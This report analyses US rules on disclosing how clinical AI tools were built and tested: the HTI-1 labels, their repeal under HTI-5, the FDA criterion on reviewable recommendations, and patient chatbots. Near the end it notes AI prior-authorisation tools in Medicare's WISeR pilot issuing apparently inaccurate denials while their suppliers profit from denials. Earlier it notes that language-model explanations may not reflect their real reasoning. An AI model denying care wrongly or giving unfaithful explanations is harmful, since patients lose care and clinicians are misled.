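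*Systematic analysis of 32,111 AI model cards characterizes documentation practice in AI* (Liang et al., 2024) examined cards from the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Developers filled in the section on training most consistently, and the sections on limitations and evaluation were among those they most often left empty. Most of the models were not commercial medical products, but limitations and evaluation are the sections that would matter most to a hospital.

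There is little published evidence on whether clinicians read these documents. Sendak and colleagues presented a design but did not test whether it changed decisions. In the hedging experiment by Kim and colleagues, most people did not open the links beside an answer, so a busy doctor probably wouldn't look for a separate page about the tool. The staff who choose and monitor a hospital's software are more likely to read the card. They could use it to decide which warnings to put on the clinician's screen, such as a note that the developer never tested the tool on children.

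## What does the law require developers and clinicians to disclose?

Federal rules in the United States have required some developers to tell clinicians how they built and tested a medical AI tool, but that requirement ends on 28 December 2026. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also expects some software to let clinicians check the basis of its recommendations if the developer wants to avoid having it regulated as a medical device. Neither policy requires developers to state how likely a particular answer is to be right, or doctors to tell patients about the use of AI. States and other countries can set their own requirements.

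### What record software companies had to tell clinicians

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the Department of Health and Human Services, runs a certification programme for electronic health record software. Developers can choose whether to take part, but doctors and hospitals need certified software to join a Medicare programme that affects their payments, as National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* explains. In 2024, 99% of hospitals and 91% of physicians reported having a certified system, according to Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026). A condition of certification can therefore affect almost every American hospital.

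ONC used the programme to require disclosure about AI. Under a rule known as HTI-1, developers had until 31 December 2024 to provide "source attributes", a standard set of facts about each decision-support tool. Many people call the result a model card or a nutrition label. Predictive tools, such as a sepsis alert or a score for the risk of readmission, have 31 attributes, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), an essay on the rule's repeal. They include:

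- who built the tool and who paid for it
- its intended use and the patients it is meant for
- its known risks and limits
- the data it learned from
- how the developer validated it and how well it performs
- how the developer will maintain and monitor it

HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) adds that the disclosures must cover out-of-scope uses and whether the tool draws on data about patients' demographics or social circumstances. The descriptions must be in plain language.

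The label for a sepsis alert might show that the developer trained and tested it on adults in general wards and excluded children from its intended use. A children's hospital would then know not to switch it on. But the label would be the same for every patient, so it could not help a nurse judge whether a particular alert was a false alarm.

HTI-1 also required developers to manage the risks of their predictive tools. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports that this included monitoring for model drift, a shift in a tool's performance as patients or medical practice change. Without this monitoring, a label written at launch becomes less reliable.

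### Which tools had labels

HTI-1 defines a predictive tool as any tool that learns relationships from training data and produces a prediction, classification, recommendation, evaluation or analysis. ONC first proposed to cover every such tool that certified software enabled, but many commenters said this was too broad. The final rule covers only tools that a developer supplies as part of its own certified product, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy.

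A hospital could therefore get a label for the sepsis alert that came with its record system but none for a similar alert from another company. Doctors also get no label when they open ChatGPT in a browser or use a reference assistant that the hospital buys separately.

Language models inside the record system are less clearly covered. Mondaq's *ONC Final Rule on Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability Focuses on AI* concludes that they would probably count as predictive tools if the system's vendor supplied them and clinicians used them to support decisions. On that reading, a built-in assistant that suggests diagnoses needs a label, but one that only tidies the wording of a visit note might not.

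### Why ONC removed the requirement

ASTP/ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2025) proposed ending the requirement to provide the labels. It was published on 29 December 2025, just under a year after the deadline for providing them. ONC published the final rule, HTI-5, on 28 October 2026. From 28 December 2026, developers no longer have to provide source attributes for predictive tools or for "evidence-based" tools, which apply set rules such as a guideline's reminder to test. The duty to manage the risks of predictive tools ends on the same day. Developers may still provide the labels.

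ONC scaled back other parts of the proposal, dropping 14 of the programme's 60 certification criteria instead of the 34 it had planned. The American Hospital Association had asked it to keep the decision-support criterion and the criteria on privacy and security, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule*. ONC kept the privacy and security criteria but still removed the AI labels.

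It argued mainly that clinicians rarely opened the labels while caring for patients. It also argued that the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and the federal rule against discrimination in health care. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability* notes that the earlier proposal cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility.

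The claim about readership is plausible and fits the evidence that few people open the links beside an AI answer. But National Law Review attributes it to reports from developers, who had to bear the cost of the labels. HTI-1 also let developers put the information behind a link or several levels down in a menu. ONC's *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024) was still encouraging clinicians to ask their managers and software suppliers to "show me the source attributes!" Some clinicians may have ignored the labels because they didn't know about them or couldn't easily find them.

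The cost argument for removing the AI labels is hard to assess because ONC's estimated savings of $1.55 billion also come from removing testing plans, automated reporting and a dozen other requirements. Pennic reports that this total represents $108.1 million a year from 2027, continuing indefinitely and discounted at 7% a year.

Developers generally welcomed the rule. The EHR Association (2026), which represents record software companies, said in a statement that it was pleased ONC had adopted several of its recommendations, but it did not mention the labels. ONC argues in the final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), that developers will have more time for their customers' particular needs and that lower barriers to certification will increase competition.

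### The case for keeping the labels

According to Nonalgorithmic, a large majority of the public comments opposed removing the labels. Some commenters pointed out that the real readers are the hospital staff who buy software, govern its use and investigate safety problems. These staff can ask for the label before the hospital starts using a tool, and later compare what the tool did with what the supplier promised. Busy doctors benefit from this work even if they never see the label.

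That answers much of ONC's argument about readership. If few clinicians open a label during a consultation, there is little reason to require developers to build a screen that shows it then. But the hospital still needs the information, and usually only the developer has it.

Hospitals and clinicians also objected that the change leaves them to vet AI tools themselves, as Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026) reports. Other commenters warned that developers could charge extra for functions they no longer have to provide. ONC replied that customers probably already pay for these functions, and that separate charges would at least show what each one costs. In its economic analysis, ONC assumes that developers will invest their savings in new technology instead of lowering prices, so hospitals could take on extra work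 without paying less for their software.

Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the 31 attributes into their purchase contracts and to require them again whenever the model changes. This could work well for a large hospital group with lawyers and an AI committee, but a rural clinic has less power to insist on such terms. If every hospital wrote its own list, suppliers would have to answer many different questionnaires, and buyers would find it harder to compare products.

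ONC's suggestion that other rules can make up for the repeal is only partly convincing. Many decision-support tools fall outside the FDA's device review, and Nonalgorithmic argues that the rule against discrimination is the only federal protection left for those tools. A tool that was equally wrong about everyone might not break that rule. The repeal also takes away the source attributes, which ONC told clinicians in 2024 could help them comply with the rule.

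Defenders of the labels tend to overlook their limits. The developer writes the label, and its figures may be too favourable. Epic's figures for its sepsis model, for instance, were well above what researchers in Michigan measured. A label could have shown a hospital which patients and hours Epic's figures covered, but someone would still have had to check the figures. HTI-1 was also in force for less than two years, a short time in which to show whether labels improve care.

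ONC has said that future rules may revisit parts of AI oversight, and Legal 500 expects that ONC could propose its next rule, HTI-6, before the end of 2026. It is unclear whether future rules would include any new duty to disclose.

### When clinical software avoids device regulation

FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains that Congress excluded some medical software from the legal definition of a medical device in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. To qualify for this exemption, decision-support software must meet four conditions. One is that it supports a health professional in preventing, diagnosing or treating disease. Another, usually called criterion 4, is that the developer intends the professional to be able "to independently review the basis" of each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

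Software that fails criterion 4 may be regulated as a device, but its developer hasn't broken a disclosure law. The exemption therefore gives developers a commercial reason to explain their software's recommendations, though some may prefer to go through device regulation.

According to the law firm Frier Levitt, the FDA recommends that, to meet criterion 4, the software or its labelling state the intended use, the intended patients, the required inputs, and how the developer built and validated the algorithm. Most of this overlaps with the source attributes. The list of required inputs is particularly useful. If the labelling of a tool for childhood fevers lists age as a required input, a doctor who gets advice without entering the age has reason to distrust that advice.

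A reference assistant might recommend halving a drug's dose in kidney failure. A pharmacist can check the reasoning in a minute if the assistant shows the patient's latest kidney test and the passage in the drug's official label. If the assistant refers only to current medical literature, the pharmacist has nothing to review, even if the dose is reasonable.

### What changed in January 2026

The FDA issued revised guidance on 6 January 2026 and replaced it with another version on 29 January. Before these revisions, software had to give a list of treatment options to stay outside device regulation. According to Hooper Lundy, the FDA now says it will not enforce device requirements against software that gives one clinically appropriate recommendation and meets the other conditions.

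This is sensible where medicine offers only one reasonable choice, since listing inferior treatments would help nobody. But it also removes a reason for developers to show alternatives. A clinician who sees one option has less reason to reconsider it, and the software may have been what classified the others as inappropriate.

The other change concerns software for time-critical decisions. The earlier guidance treated it as failing the condition on supporting a professional's judgement. The new version moves the issue to criterion 4, because a clinician who must act at once may be unable to review anything. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) concludes that the overall approach is unchanged and that the FDA still hasn't said when a decision counts as time-critical. National Law Review adds that the FDA will also consider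 how automated the software is, and that at least one passage in the new version still uses the older test, possibly by oversight.

The concern about time is well founded, but in the trials of automation bias, flawed advice misled even physicians who had no patients waiting. Explanations also did little to stop clinicians from following a biased model. Criterion 4 depends on whether the developer intends clinicians to be able to review the basis of a recommendation, so a tool can satisfy it even if most clinicians never do.

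A language model's explanation may not reflect how it reached its answer. Clinicians can't use that explanation to check the answer independently of the model, but they can verify a quotation from a guideline. A hospital should therefore look for such quotations when a supplier says its tool is open to review.

### Chatbots for patients

A chatbot that advises patients directly cannot rely on this exemption, because it requires a health professional to review the recommendation. Covington notes that the 2026 guidance covers only software for professionals, not tools for patients and consumers. Developers of health chatbots therefore lack a clear federal statement of what they should disclose.

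Such a chatbot may still fall outside device regulation because of what its developer says it is for. *(Don't Fear) the Regulator*, the law firm AGG's summary of the FDA's 2026 policies, explains that general wellness products can stay outside device regulation if they avoid claims that imply diagnosis or treatment. A chatbot that helps people sleep better or plan meals fits this description more easily than one that interprets chest pain.

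OpenAI's statement that ChatGPT Health is "not intended for diagnosis or treatment" informs users about the product, but it may also help the company argue that the product isn't a medical device. The FDA doesn't have to accept a developer's description, and the guidance doesn't settle whether ChatGPT Health is a device.

A rule that depends on what developers claim about their products can discourage honest communication. Suppose a developer has tested its chatbot thoroughly on chest pain and wants to publish how often it misses a heart attack. That figure would help users, but publishing it would suggest that the developer expects people to use the chatbot for diagnosis. A vague statement about supporting medical care carries less legal risk but tells users much less. How often developers hold back test results for this reason is unknown.

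### Does either rule cover a particular answer?

The two policies mostly concern the tool as a whole. The FDA's guidance comes closer to covering individual answers, because a clinician has to be able to review the basis of each recommendation.

| Policy | Who informs whom | Use of AI | The tool's testing | Reliability of one answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HTI-1, until 28 December 2026 | Record software company to its users | Indirectly, through the label | Yes | No |
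| HTI-5, from 28 December 2026 | No duty to provide source attributes | No | No | No |
| FDA guidance, criterion 4 | Developer to clinician, as a condition of the exemption | Indirectly, through the description of the algorithm | Yes, as a recommendation | Partly: its basis, but no estimate of how likely it is to be right |

A paediatrician seeing the feverish seven-week-old could learn from an HTI-1 label which age groups the developer had tested. Under the FDA's recommendations, the paediatrician could also learn that the tool needs the baby's age. The parent asking a chatbot at home would get neither piece of information.

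A law requiring a confidence figure with every answer would be easy to write but could make matters worse. Stated confidence often distinguishes poorly between right and wrong answers, and people might trust a legally required "90%" more than one a company chose to display. A duty to name missing facts would be easier to check, because reviewers could compare a reply with a list of the facts the decision depends on, but someone would have to write those lists for thousands of situations.

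### Enforcement

Lawyers' accounts of HTI-5 say that the department's inspector general is investigating cases of information blocking, which means interfering with access to electronic health information or its exchange. ONC has also said that it is sending notices to certified developers that don't comply with its programme. But neither National Law Review nor Legal 500 mentions a penalty for a missing or misleading AI label. The Texas settlement with Pieces Technologies concerned claims the company had chosen to advertise, so it shows that a state can act against allegedly deceptive figures without a rule on model cards.

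Closer supervision can uncover problems with AI, as Medicare's WISeR pilot shows. The pilot uses AI to help decide in advance whether to approve certain treatments in six states. Nonalgorithmic reports that the agency that runs Medicare sent compliance demands to four of the six AI suppliers in the first three months, over problems including late decisions and apparently inaccurate denials. The agency did not announce the demands, but the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained the records through a lawsuit and released them in October 2026.

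In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and the figure rose to 84% after clinicians' review. The reviewers therefore approved about 58% of the requests that the AI had not (22 of every 38). This is not an error rate, because some of those requests may have been doubtful cases that the system was designed to pass to a person. Nonalgorithmic also points out that the suppliers are paid partly from the savings on denied requests, and argues that the labels existed to reveal such interests. HTI-1 would probably not have covered these tools, since it applies only to those supplied with certified record software.
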